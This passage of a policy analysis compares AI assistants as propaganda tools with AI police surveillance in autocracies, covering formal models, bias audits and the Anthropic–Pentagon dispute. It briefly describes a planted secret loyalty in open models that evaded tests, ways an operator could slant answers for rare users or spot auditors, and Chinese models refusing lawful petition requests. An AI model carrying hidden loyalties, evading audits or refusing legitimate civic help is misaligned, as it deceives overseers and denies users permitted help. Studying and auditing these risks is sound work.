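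The effect sizes from the two kinds of research can't be compared directly because they measure different outcomes. An open conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, and more police AI made the effect of weather on unrest 0.23 standard deviations smaller. A small change in opinion can decide a close and honest election, but may make no difference under a ruler who falsifies the count. A small fall in unrest may not matter much either, since China's government survived all 9,267 events in the data.

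Protests are nevertheless more directly linked to a ruler's removal than survey answers are. This makes the surveillance study more relevant evidence, but the settings differ too much for a fair comparison. The persuasion research took place in two democracies, where AI had to compete with many other sources, and the facial recognition research took place in China, where police have money, cameras and few legal limits. Each tool might perform quite differently in the other setting.

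Chen and Yang's experiment is the only one of these studies that measured both beliefs and plans to protest in an autocracy. The students came to trust their government less but did not plan to protest more, which seems to favor limiting surveillance first. However, people who join protests only after others act would respond the same way, since a student who learns something most of the country does not know has little reason to expect others to protest. An experiment on a small group cannot show what would happen if everyone learned the same thing at once.

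The two sets of evidence also involve different technologies. The surveillance data end in 2020 and cover facial recognition, not language models that read private messages. The persuasion experiments used recent models, but none tested a national assistant that people had relied on for years. A fairer test would follow regions of one autocracy as they adopted a politically aligned assistant and police AI at different times, and measure protest in each. The government could collect these data but would have little reason to publish them.

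For now, the evidence favors surveillance as a way to reduce local unrest within months. Police facial recognition has a measured effect on unrest, and no experiment has found that an AI assistant can do the same. Over a decade, persuasion could matter more, because control of information affects what people know and whether they blame the ruler. The Beijing students' opinions changed a great deal once they read uncensored news, so censorship had been shaping them. Nobody has yet measured how much an AI assistant would add to the effect of censorship.

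## Whether blocking one tool pushes rulers toward the other

A ruler who loses one tool still has the other. If foreign pressure forces a national chatbot to answer questions about an election honestly, the government can still arrest people who complain about the result. If propaganda and repression are complements, limiting either weakens both, so defenders can start with whichever is easier to limit. If they are substitutes, limiting one may achieve little because the ruler can rely more on the other.

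Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how rulers choose between propaganda and repression. Their results differ, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the cost of repression, which AI could reduce. The models cover propaganda of every kind, so they apply to AI assistants only where people get much of their political information from assistants.

### How punishment can help propaganda

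*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023) models a country whose citizens do not know whether the ruler is good, meaning that the ruler wants what they want. A citizen supports the ruler if she thinks the probability that the ruler is good is at least p − r, where p is her willingness to protest and r is the punishment she expects for opposing the ruler.

The ruler also chooses the level of propaganda, β, which is the probability that the media describe a bad ruler as good. They always describe a good ruler as good. If the ruler is bad and the media don't hide it, a scandal gets out and everyone learns the truth. Citizens know β, so with more propaganda they hear good news more often but believe it less.

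Suppose that p is 0.5 and that all citizens initially think there is a 0.2 chance that the ruler is good. This is a simplification, since citizens in the full model start with different beliefs. After good news, their belief rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8β). Without punishment, this must reach 0.5 for them to support the ruler, so the highest β that still persuades them is 0.25. Good news then arrives, and people support the ruler, with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.40.

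If r rises to 0.2, belief needs to reach only 0.3, so the ruler can raise β to 0.58, and the chance of support rises to 0.67. The threat of punishment lets the ruler lie more often because people need less convincing, but it doesn't make anyone think better of the ruler.

Now suppose that a limit holds β at 0.25 or below. The table shows the chance of support with and without the limit.

| Expected punishment (r) | Belief needed for support | Best β without the limit | Support without the limit | Support with the limit |
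|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Any | 100% | 100% |

With the limit in place, punishment gains the ruler nothing until it reaches 0.5. Bad news about a bad ruler still gets out three times in four, and a citizen who is certain the ruler is bad will not give in to a milder threat. This is why Gitmez and Sonin call the two tools complements. So limiting propaganda would also make repression less worthwhile, and limiting repression would force the ruler to use less propaganda.

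The same pattern holds in a version of the model where the ruler removes opponents in advance. A secret police force labels each citizen a skeptic or trustworthy, with some errors, and the ruler purges those labeled skeptics. Those who remain think better of the ruler, so the ruler can give them more propaganda. An AI system that scored people's loyalty could do the labeling. Albrecht (2026), in *A Price Theory of Propaganda*, also finds that the tools are complements, partly because a coercive ruler can make people consume propaganda they would otherwise avoid.

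In the last row of the table, everyone complies whatever they believe, so the ruler no longer needs propaganda. Gitmez and Sonin exclude this case by assuming that the cost of each further increase in punishment grows without limit as r approaches p, so the ruler always keeps r below p.

That is reasonable when repression requires a great many people. By the figures Gitmez and Sonin cite, Stalin's Great Terror of the late 1930s killed about 700,000 people and sent another 800,000 to prisons and labor camps, but reached only about 1% of the Soviet population. But r is the expected punishment, which is the chance that the state catches an opponent multiplied by the severity of the penalty. To make r equal 0.5, a state that catches 1% of opponents needs a penalty of 50 on the model's scale, while one that catches half of them needs a penalty of only 1. Automated identification could therefore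 make full repression feasible without harsher penalties.

### When repression becomes cheap

The example gives a different answer if each 0.1 of expected punishment, up to full repression, adds the same burden for the ruler. We measure this burden in percentage points of support and assume the ruler chooses whatever leaves the most support after subtracting it.

| Cost of each 0.1 of punishment | Punishment without the limit on propaganda | Support | Punishment with the limit | Support |
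|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 15 points | 0.3 | 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 10 points | 0.3 | 100% | 0.5 | 100% |

At 15 points, the tools are complements. The limit on propaganda makes moderate punishment useless, and full punishment is too expensive, so the ruler gives up repression altogether. At 10 points, the tools are substitutes, and under the same limit the ruler raises punishment to 0.5, which leaves people more repressed and just as obedient. A ban on punishment would hold support at 40% in every row.

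A stricter limit on propaganda can also backfire. In this case, a complete limit would provoke the repression that a partial one would end. If the media always told the truth, β would be zero and a ruler who didn't repress would have a 20% chance of support. At 15 points, full repression takes away 75 points and leaves 25, which is slightly better.

Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015) reaches the opposite conclusion from Gitmez and Sonin, but its model also excludes cheap full repression. In that model, an early version of the one behind their later work on spin dictators, repression comes out of the same budget as propaganda, censorship and bribes to the elite. Repression deters revolt, but it takes money from methods that do more to keep the ruler in power. The ruler therefore spends nothing on it unless the other methods stop working, for example because the economy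 is so bad that nobody believes good news. This is why Guriev and Treisman call repression a substitute for the other tools.

This result depends on the shared budget and on the assumption that costs rise in proportion to use. Guriev and Treisman also assume that no ruler can afford enough repression to make revolt pointless, and they note that a ruler who could would never use anything else. Limiting propaganda therefore still helps in their model. An incompetent ruler whose propaganda convinces nobody will fall, because the police can discourage a revolt but cannot rule it out. Limiting repression matters only in a crisis, when the ruler has run out of other options.

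In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a government decides how much bad news to block and then, if any gets out, whether to pay for repression. Repression always secures obedience at a price the government can afford. Censorship also has a drawback, because it hides bad news from the government as well as the public.

With the numbers from the earlier example, the government would block 25% of bad news and repress 60% of the time. If new technology kept it from blocking more than 10%, it would repress 72% of the time. People would obey in both cases, so the limit on censorship would cost the ruler money without reducing support. If the government could not repress, support would fall from 100% to 40%. In this model, limiting repression first is clearly the better choice.

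It also implies that how often a government represses depends on how hard people are to persuade, and that a cheaper police force would not repress more often. If people initially saw only a 10% chance that the ruler was good, the government would repress 80% of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues describe repression as a backstop for when censorship fails. They add that much censorship may depend on repression, because informed people keep quiet when they fear punishment. A limit on punishment could then let more bad news out.

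*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows how the tools can change from complements to substitutes as repression becomes easier. A repressive ruler has trouble learning what people think because they pretend to be loyal. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu seemed shocked when a crowd jeered him in December 1989, four days before his execution. A ruler who cannot tell whether there is a threat may mobilize the police needlessly or make the fatal mistake of doing nothing.

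A partly rigged election can help a ruler because a win persuades opponents that the ruler may really be popular. If the state can build only a moderately repressive apparatus, such elections complement repression. They let the ruler repress more, because a win can reassure opponents who no longer trust public displays of loyalty. If the state can build a very repressive apparatus, such elections can substitute for repression. A ruler who can't hold them may rely on force alone, while one who can may repress less, so taking away the ruler's means of persuasion could increase repression. The paper is mainly about elections, and AI assistants might work differently, but automation would move a ruler toward the second case by raising the level of repression the state can achieve.

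### What if people don't know how biased their news is?

In these models, citizens know how biased their news is and discount it correctly. The persuasion experiments suggest that real people don't, since participants could hardly tell when an AI model was making things up. If everyone in the example believed what they heard, the ruler could win everyone's support by setting β to 1, so punishment would add nothing and limiting propaganda would be much more valuable.

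But people who do think carefully may distrust an assistant that its operator can change within minutes, and the less they trust it, the more its propaganda depends on repression. Gitmez and Sonin consider a ruler who can sometimes turn bad news into good after the fact. In their example, a ruler who could do this half the time would persuade nobody without punishment, because people would discount good news too heavily. With an expected punishment of 0.2, the same ruler would have a 67% chance of support.

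### Divided societies and tailored messages

*Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, 2025) finds that propaganda is less effective where people's views differ more, because one public message has to suit everyone. The ruler then has to rely more on repression and can gain from making society less diverse.

For example, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the ruler is good and no one expects punishment. If everyone knows the odds, the ruler can set β to 0.43 and win 60% support on average. Now suppose half of the people think the chance is 0.2 and the other half think it is 0.4, so the average is still 0.3. The skeptical half will ignore good news unless β is 0.25 or less, so the ruler does best by setting it to 0.25, which wins 48% support. In a divided society, propaganda already works badly, so a defender would gain less from limiting it and more from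 limiting repression.

An assistant could remove this protection by telling each person what they are willing to believe. If it used a β of 0.25 for the skeptics and 0.67 for everyone else, average support would rise to 62%, slightly more than in the united society.

Gitmez and Sonin doubt that rulers can tailor propaganda to each person. If people can choose their source, they will prefer the more truthful one, and everyone will end up with the version meant for skeptics. More generally, they prove that tailoring gains the ruler nothing when people have this choice. It helps only if people have no other source and the ruler knows each person's attitude, but skeptics have good reason to hide what they think.

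Years of private conversations with an assistant might reveal what would persuade a particular person, and so might the messages and movements that police collect. Surveillance would then make propaganda more effective, which is another way the two tools could complement each other. Limiting the sharing of personal data between police and assistants would weaken both tools. Competition between assistants would also weaken both, as long as users could tell which assistant was more honest.

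### Evidence from Russia

Russia increased both propaganda and repression after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Gitmez and Sonin write that the government closed independent media and introduced harsh penalties for journalists and ordinary people who shared information on social media. It arrested thousands of opponents or forced them out of the country, and opposition politicians received prison terms of 8 to 25 years. Gitmez and Sonin treat this as an example of propaganda and repression acting as complements, although they do not measure how much propaganda increased.

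The 2022 model by Gehlbach and colleagues explains part of this. In the paper, finished a few weeks before the invasion, they suggested that Russia was becoming more repressive because people were getting harder to persuade. They pointed to a crackdown on the opposition in 2021, when Putin's popularity was falling. But Russia also censored more, while their model implies that a government should censor less as people become more skeptical, because skeptics are more likely to take silence as a sign of bad news. If the initial belief in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the government would block 11% of bad news instead of 25%.

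Guriev and Treisman's model fits the idea that rulers turn to repression only once persuasion no longer works well enough. It fits less well with propaganda increasing alongside repression, because the two draw on the same budget, although the government may have decided to spend more on both. Gitmez and Sonin's model predicts that both will rise if repression becomes easier. The war may have had that effect, for example by making it easier to treat critics as traitors.

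Of the three, Gitmez and Sonin's model probably fits Russia best, but the case is weak evidence for any of them. The war gave the government more to hide and more opponents to fear, so it could have led the government to use both tools more even if neither made the other more useful. No one blocked Russia from using either tool, so the case doesn't show how its use of the other would have changed, which is what a defender most needs to know.

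It is also uncertain how much Russian repression increased. In *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) combine news reports of state violence against civilians with monthly polls on approval of the opposition to estimate both the repression the public sees and the repression the state hides. Open repression rose between 2020 and 2025, with sharp increases around events such as the invasion and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. But their estimate of total repression stayed near its maximum throughout. If that is right, the government may have moved from hidden to open repression without becoming much more repressive overall.

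However, their formula makes a high estimate almost inevitable. Total repression is 1 − s × (q − q′) / (1 − q), where s is the share of days with reported repression, and q and q′ are the opposition's approval at the start and end of the month. If approval fell from 30% to 28% and repression was reported on 40% of days, the result would be 0.99. The estimate is close to 1 in any month when approval changes little, regardless of how much secret repression occurs. The polls also come from a firm with links to the government. Titova and colleagues present the Russian estimates only as a demonstration of their method.

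Defenders can still use their more general warning that when concealment becomes easier, a government may repress more in total while less of it is visible. Under Brazil's military dictatorship, open and hidden repression tended to move in opposite directions, according to the country's truth commission records. A limit on mass arrests might therefore push a ruler toward secret detentions or invented tax charges instead of toward propaganda.

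Evidence from Stalin's Soviet Union more directly supports the view that propaganda and repression are complements. Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* summarizes research by Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth comparing places with stronger and weaker radio reception. Places with stronger reception had more repression, and a disproportionate share of it fell on people whose sentences the state later reversed. Besides persuading listeners, radio apparently made repression easier to coordinate and monitor. Limiting state radio might therefore have reduced repression too.

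Censorship can also protect a ruler from the anger that repression causes, because people who do not hear about arrests cannot be angry about them. *Why Censorship Determines Whether Repression Sparks Backlash* summarizes a 2023 article by Grigore Pop-Eleches and Lucan Way, which used repeated surveys of the same people in Moldova. An AI assistant that left out the arrests could protect the ruler in the same way, so honest assistants might make repression riskier.

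### Choosing one limit

If a defender can impose only one limit, the better choice depends on how popular the ruler is. In the main example, people start out skeptical, so a ban on punishment has a large effect. But if they initially think there is a 0.6 chance that the ruler is good, they will support the ruler unless they hear bad news. A ruler who blocks all bad news then has everyone's support without punishing anyone, so a ban on punishment would change nothing. Holding β at 0.25 would cut support to 70%, because most scandals would get out. Even at the lowest price of repression in the table, the ruler would do better to accept that loss than to repress fully.

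Limiting AI assistants first is therefore most useful against a ruler people already trust, such as an elected leader starting to weaken the courts, while limiting automated repression first is most useful against a ruler who has lost that trust. A legislature usually has to choose before it knows which kind of ruler it will face, and a trusted ruler may lose that trust after a recession or a lost war.

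Limiting propaganda is more likely to push a ruler toward repression when repression requires fewer people. Delhi deployed more than 35,000 security personnel around a single protest, which suggests that full repression still requires a lot of people there. A limit on propaganda is unlikely to provoke it in those conditions. China's police can already identify many more people with fewer officers on patrol, so a ruler there who lost control of what AI assistants say would find it easier to turn to force. If software could find most opponents and impose small penalties automatically, as Henan's health codes briefly did, a limit on propaganda alone would probably leave the ruler just as secure.

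## Which limits outsiders can check

A government can promise to keep an assistant neutral, or not to use facial recognition at protests, and then secretly break the promise. Outsiders can usually check limits on public assistants more easily than limits on surveillance, because anyone can question a chatbot but few people can see what police do with a photograph.

### How to audit an assistant

An auditor who suspects that an assistant favors one country's government can start by writing pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. A pair might ask for help with the same petition in Beijing and in Washington, ask the same question in Chinese and in English, or request the best case for each side of a dispute. Some pairs should be unrelated to politics, to show whether the assistant treats the two places or languages differently in general.

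The auditor then asks each question many times, because assistants choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested open models on 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries. They wrote six versions of each statement, including a negated one, which exposes a model that agrees with everything. They paired each version with each of 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers to each pairing, or 2,160 answers per statement.

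Next, people or another AI model score the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them, since a scorer who expects bias may see it where there is none. If the answers are in different languages, someone has to translate them first. At least two scorers should apply the same written rule so the auditor can see how often they agree.

The number of answers needed depends on how small a slant the auditor wants to find. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favorable answers to the two versions, each version needs about this many answers:

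n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). To tell a 50% rate of favorable answers from a 55% rate, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per group.

| Favorable answers to one version | Favorable answers to the other | Answers needed per group |
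|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 55 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |

A student with a small budget could detect a large slant, but detecting a very small one would take a serious project. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 1,560 answers came from 52 questions asked 30 times each, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only about as much information as 100 independent answers. Using the same questions in both groups recovers some of this loss, but adding new questions usually helps more than repeating old ones.

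### Two audits of refusals

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used matched requests to test whether Chinese models refuse what Chinese censors remove. Earlier research found that the censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people act together, whether or not the posts oppose the government.

The team wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, all for lawful and nonviolent activity. Each request came in three settings (China, a foreign democracy and an invented place), with only the city names and the word for the government changed. Half of the requests asked for help organizing people, and half only expressed an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused when asked in English.

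| Type of request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Help in organizing people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Opinion only | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi planned a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support.

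The models were stricter than the censors in one respect, because they refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Yet when the team asked the models to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly classified 95% of them as criticism that didn't organize anyone. The fourth sometimes refused to classify them.

Two AI reviewers scored the answers, and two people who checked 480 of them blind agreed almost perfectly with the AI scores. But the results depended heavily on the scoring rule. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models hedged or sent the user to official channels, without openly refusing, in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only open refusals would have overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

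The study also shows why auditors should be wary of ranking countries by their models. Relative to other harmful requests, Chinese models seemed to single out political requests more than American models did, by 18.4 percentage points. But about a quarter of all possible ways to split the eight models into two groups produced a gap at least that large, and leaving out two American models eliminated it. The comparison between settings is much stronger evidence because each model serves as its own control.

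A refusal can also come from ordinary safety training. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish such refusals from censorship by removing the political content from prompts. Half of their 3,600 prompts were based on tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries. They adapted the other half from questions that are sensitive in China, moving them to settings in six countries. A language model reduced each prompt to its topics, and the researchers asked the tested model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal of this harmless question as censorship.

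Refusals fell sharply in all seven models, which are now old. The refusal rate dropped from 37% to 7% in GPT-4o and from 32% to 1% in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The drop was smaller, from 26% to 12%, in a Llama model trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest remaining rate, 27%, but that figure means little because 87% of its answers to the harmless questions were unusable.

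This method separates the two causes only roughly. Reducing a prompt to its topics removes any harmful request along with the politics, so the drop in refusals does not show which of the two had caused the refusals. A model may also agree to discuss Tibet and then refuse the next question about it. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the request the same and changing the country.

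Yadav and colleagues also tried a more direct method on two small models, erasing the internal information that distinguishes political prompts from others. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, which suggests that political content had triggered many of the refusals. But the same procedure made a third model stop working, so damage to the model could explain part of the drop. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which most leading companies keep secret.

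### The companies' own tests

AI companies have begun to publish tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political positions. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test scores how well a model engages with opposing views and also tracks how often it refuses. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that, in its own testing, GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of the company's previous models.

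Outsiders should treat such scores with some caution, because Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in the sense that the test measures and used Claude models as graders. Anthropic repeated part of the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to different standards. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

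The companies also have commercial reasons to score well. Fortune notes that the Trump administration's purchasing rules have made complaints about bias a serious business risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic's idea of neutrality aligns Claude with current US political demands. A test built on opposing viewpoints also may not reveal whether an assistant leaves out a ruler's corruption case, and such omissions matter more for entrenchment. Still, Anthropic has released its method, so others can repeat and change the test.

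### What these audits miss

Auditors normally use new accounts, which an assistant that remembers its users may treat differently from established ones. Suppose an operator slants answers for only one user in 10,000, such as army officers or students who have asked about protests. An auditor with 100 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 1% chance of including any of these users. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Users could give up some privacy and donate their conversations to researchers, who would still need to know how the assistant answered other people.

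An operator can also change an assistant after the test. A government could add a new system prompt two weeks before an election and remove it afterward. An auditor who tested on one random day each month would have slightly less than a 50% chance of testing in that period. The operator might also recognize the auditor, since few ordinary users send hundreds of nearly identical political questions. Frequent tests from many ordinary-looking accounts reduce both problems. If the model's weights are public, anyone can test a copy that never changes, but the public service may run the same model with different instructions.

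Hidden objectives are even harder for outsiders to check. Outside tests mostly missed the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in open models. Large customers worry about this too. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a hearing in a related case, Judge Neomi Rao also called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon tests each Claude model with realistic prompts before use. These tests should reveal a general slant, but probably not a loyalty that affects behavior only in rare circumstances.

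Auditors can learn things from a model's training data that they cannot learn by questioning the model, but only if the developer publishes the data. Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed. This does not prove that the data caused the models' positions, but auditors can use the correlation to decide where to look.

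Disagreement about what counts as neutral affects measurement too, so two honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the same assistant. Ceron and colleagues had two people label the political positions in 200 documents. Their agreement averaged 0.66 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two agreed much more about environmental protection (0.89) than about restrictive financial policy (0.48).

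A rule that requires equal treatment is easier to check than one that requires neutrality. An outsider can see that Kimi helped with a petition in Canada and refused to help with one in China, and doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be.

### Traces of surveillance

Outsiders cannot search police databases, so they have to infer how a government watches people from what they can see. The equipment is often the easiest part to see, and the police van at Jantar Mantar even displayed its matches on a screen. Usually, though, a passerby who sees a camera cannot tell whether software is identifying the people it films.

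Official purchasing records fill some of this gap. A tender shows what an agency wants, as the one from Zhangjiang did, and a contract shows what it bought and from whom. Beraja and colleagues could measure the spread of police AI across China because the government had left such contracts public. But a contract does not show whether the system works or whom police use it against. A government can also stop publishing contracts once it knows researchers are reading them.

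Leaked files can reveal more, such as the names on a watchlist or the rules for adding someone, but outsiders must then confirm that the files are genuine and current. Courts can force officials to answer questions, which is how the number of people identified at Jantar Mantar became public. This works only where someone can sue and judges are independent, and the answers cover only what the case is about.

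Even secretive tools sometimes leave evidence with their targets. Spyware runs on the victim's phone, where a specialist may find traces of it. Privacy International's October 2026 report covers spyware cases from a dozen countries, including Poland, Egypt and Mexico, as well as a European Parliament inquiry and litigation over spyware used against people from the Gulf states living in Britain. By contrast, software that reads messages a state has already collected leaves no traces on the target's phone.

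### Inside a closed network

Even the company that built an AI system may be unable to see how a government uses it. The clearest evidence comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought in 2026. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, testified under oath about how the military uses Claude. Some copies run on classified systems that defense contractors operate. These systems are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Ramasamy stated that once Claude is on them, "Anthropic has no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model". The testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

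Anthropic had a motive to understate its control over the model, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military operations. But the government also had a strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, and its lawyer instead told the judge that he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change the model without the Pentagon's consent. In April, the company also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

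According to the district court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. Its ban on mass surveillance of Americans was only a contract term, and it had no technical means of enforcing it. By contrast, the company can detect some harmful uses of the commercial version of Claude as they happen and sometimes stop them.

The Pentagon can test Claude for hidden slant before using it, but Anthropic cannot check whether the Pentagon honors its commitments. If an analyst asked Claude to go through millions of Americans' messages and list the president's critics, the company would probably learn of it only if someone told it, which is possible. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the court record does not show how much the executive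 knew.

The military version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector, a judge or a congressional committee with the right clearance might be able to use them to look for abuse. This check would come from another part of the state, and it would require someone to preserve the records and the law to give the reviewers access.

### Why counting chips is not enough

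Outsiders can learn a good deal about the computers that AI runs on. Large data centers are visible from above, use a lot of electricity and need chips that only a few companies make. A limit on how many chips a government may own could therefore be fairly easy to verify, since inspectors would only have to count them.

Outsiders would find it harder to check a limit on how the government uses its chips. The same chip can translate hospital records in the morning and sort intercepted messages in the afternoon, and the building looks much the same from outside. Electricity consumption shows that the chips are running, and a chip that reported its own location would show where it is, but neither would show whose messages the government is reading with them.

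Reading messages may not take many chips. Suppose 10 million people each write 2,000 words a day, and one chip running a small language model can read 10,000 words a second. About 24 chips could read everything they write, while a large AI data center has tens of thousands. An inspector who measured only the center's total activity would not notice those 24. To learn what the chips were used for, the inspector would need to see the software, the data or the records of user requests, which a government would hide first.

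### Detection, proof and attribution

To enforce a limit, outsiders have to notice a possible breach, gather evidence that others will accept, and show who is responsible. Which of these steps is difficult differs between AI assistants and surveillance.

| Practice | Detection | Proof | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant in a public assistant | Easy if the slant is large | Others can repeat the test | Hard, because slant has several possible causes |
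| Slant aimed at one user | Hard | Depends on the user's own records | Hard |
| Cameras at a protest | Easy | Photographs and witnesses | Usually clear |
| Analysis on a closed network | Very hard | Needs insiders, leaks or a court | Usually clear once the use is known |

With public assistants, the main difficulty is determining what caused a bias. Liu and colleagues showed that Chinese models treat requests about China differently, but not whether this came from government rules, the training text or a cautious developer. American models also refused more requests about China, although Beijing does not regulate them. Outsiders could therefore only partly verify a ban on secretly instructing an assistant to favor a ruler. An audit could show that the assistant favors the ruler, but proving that someone ordered it would require internal documents. Outsiders could check an equal-treatment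 rule without those documents, because unequal answers would violate it whatever their cause.

Outsiders often know which agency is responsible for surveillance but not what it did. People in Delhi knew the camera van belonged to the police, but not which detentions, if any, began with a face match. Outsiders could fairly easily check a ban on bringing facial recognition cameras to protests, at least when the cameras are as conspicuous as that van. Without access to police records, they would find it nearly impossible to check a ban on searching ordinary footage for faces afterward.

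If assistants become more personal, limits on their politics will become harder to verify, and limits on visible police equipment may then be easier to check, the reverse of the usual situation. Hundreds of people can photograph a police camera on a mast. When a personal assistant gently discourages one student from going to a march, the only evidence is in her account, and she may not recognize it as evidence.

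Outsiders' access also depends on the country. Foreign researchers can question DeepSeek from abroad, but they cannot inspect a police station in Xinjiang. In closed autocracies, outsiders may therefore be able to test only the assistants, not the police systems. A government could also block foreigners from using its assistants by requiring a national identity number to log in.

Outsiders who question an assistant also cannot learn where its conversations are sent. A Chinese provider, which already has to monitor what users type, could give balanced answers about an election and still send the police a list of everyone who had asked.

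## Which limits can be passed and enforced

Outsiders can check a public assistant more easily than a police database, but democracies can often limit surveillance more easily than they can limit assistants. Surveillance laws restrict the state, which democratic constitutions allow and often require. Many of these constitutions also restrict the state's power to judge speech, which it would have to do to regulate what assistants say about politics. In autocracies, citizens can rarely pass either kind of law, so limits depend largely on what foreigners can withhold or supply.

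An AI company can use its contracts to set limits that the law doesn't. Anthropic tried this with the US military, and the resulting dispute is the best test so far of how well such limits hold.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gives the public, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

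That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI services contract.

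On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a label Congress designed mainly for hostile foreign suppliers. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Emil Michael had written the memo justifying this step. On March 4, the day Anthropic received a letter about the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

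Anthropic sued in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer statute. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
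| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

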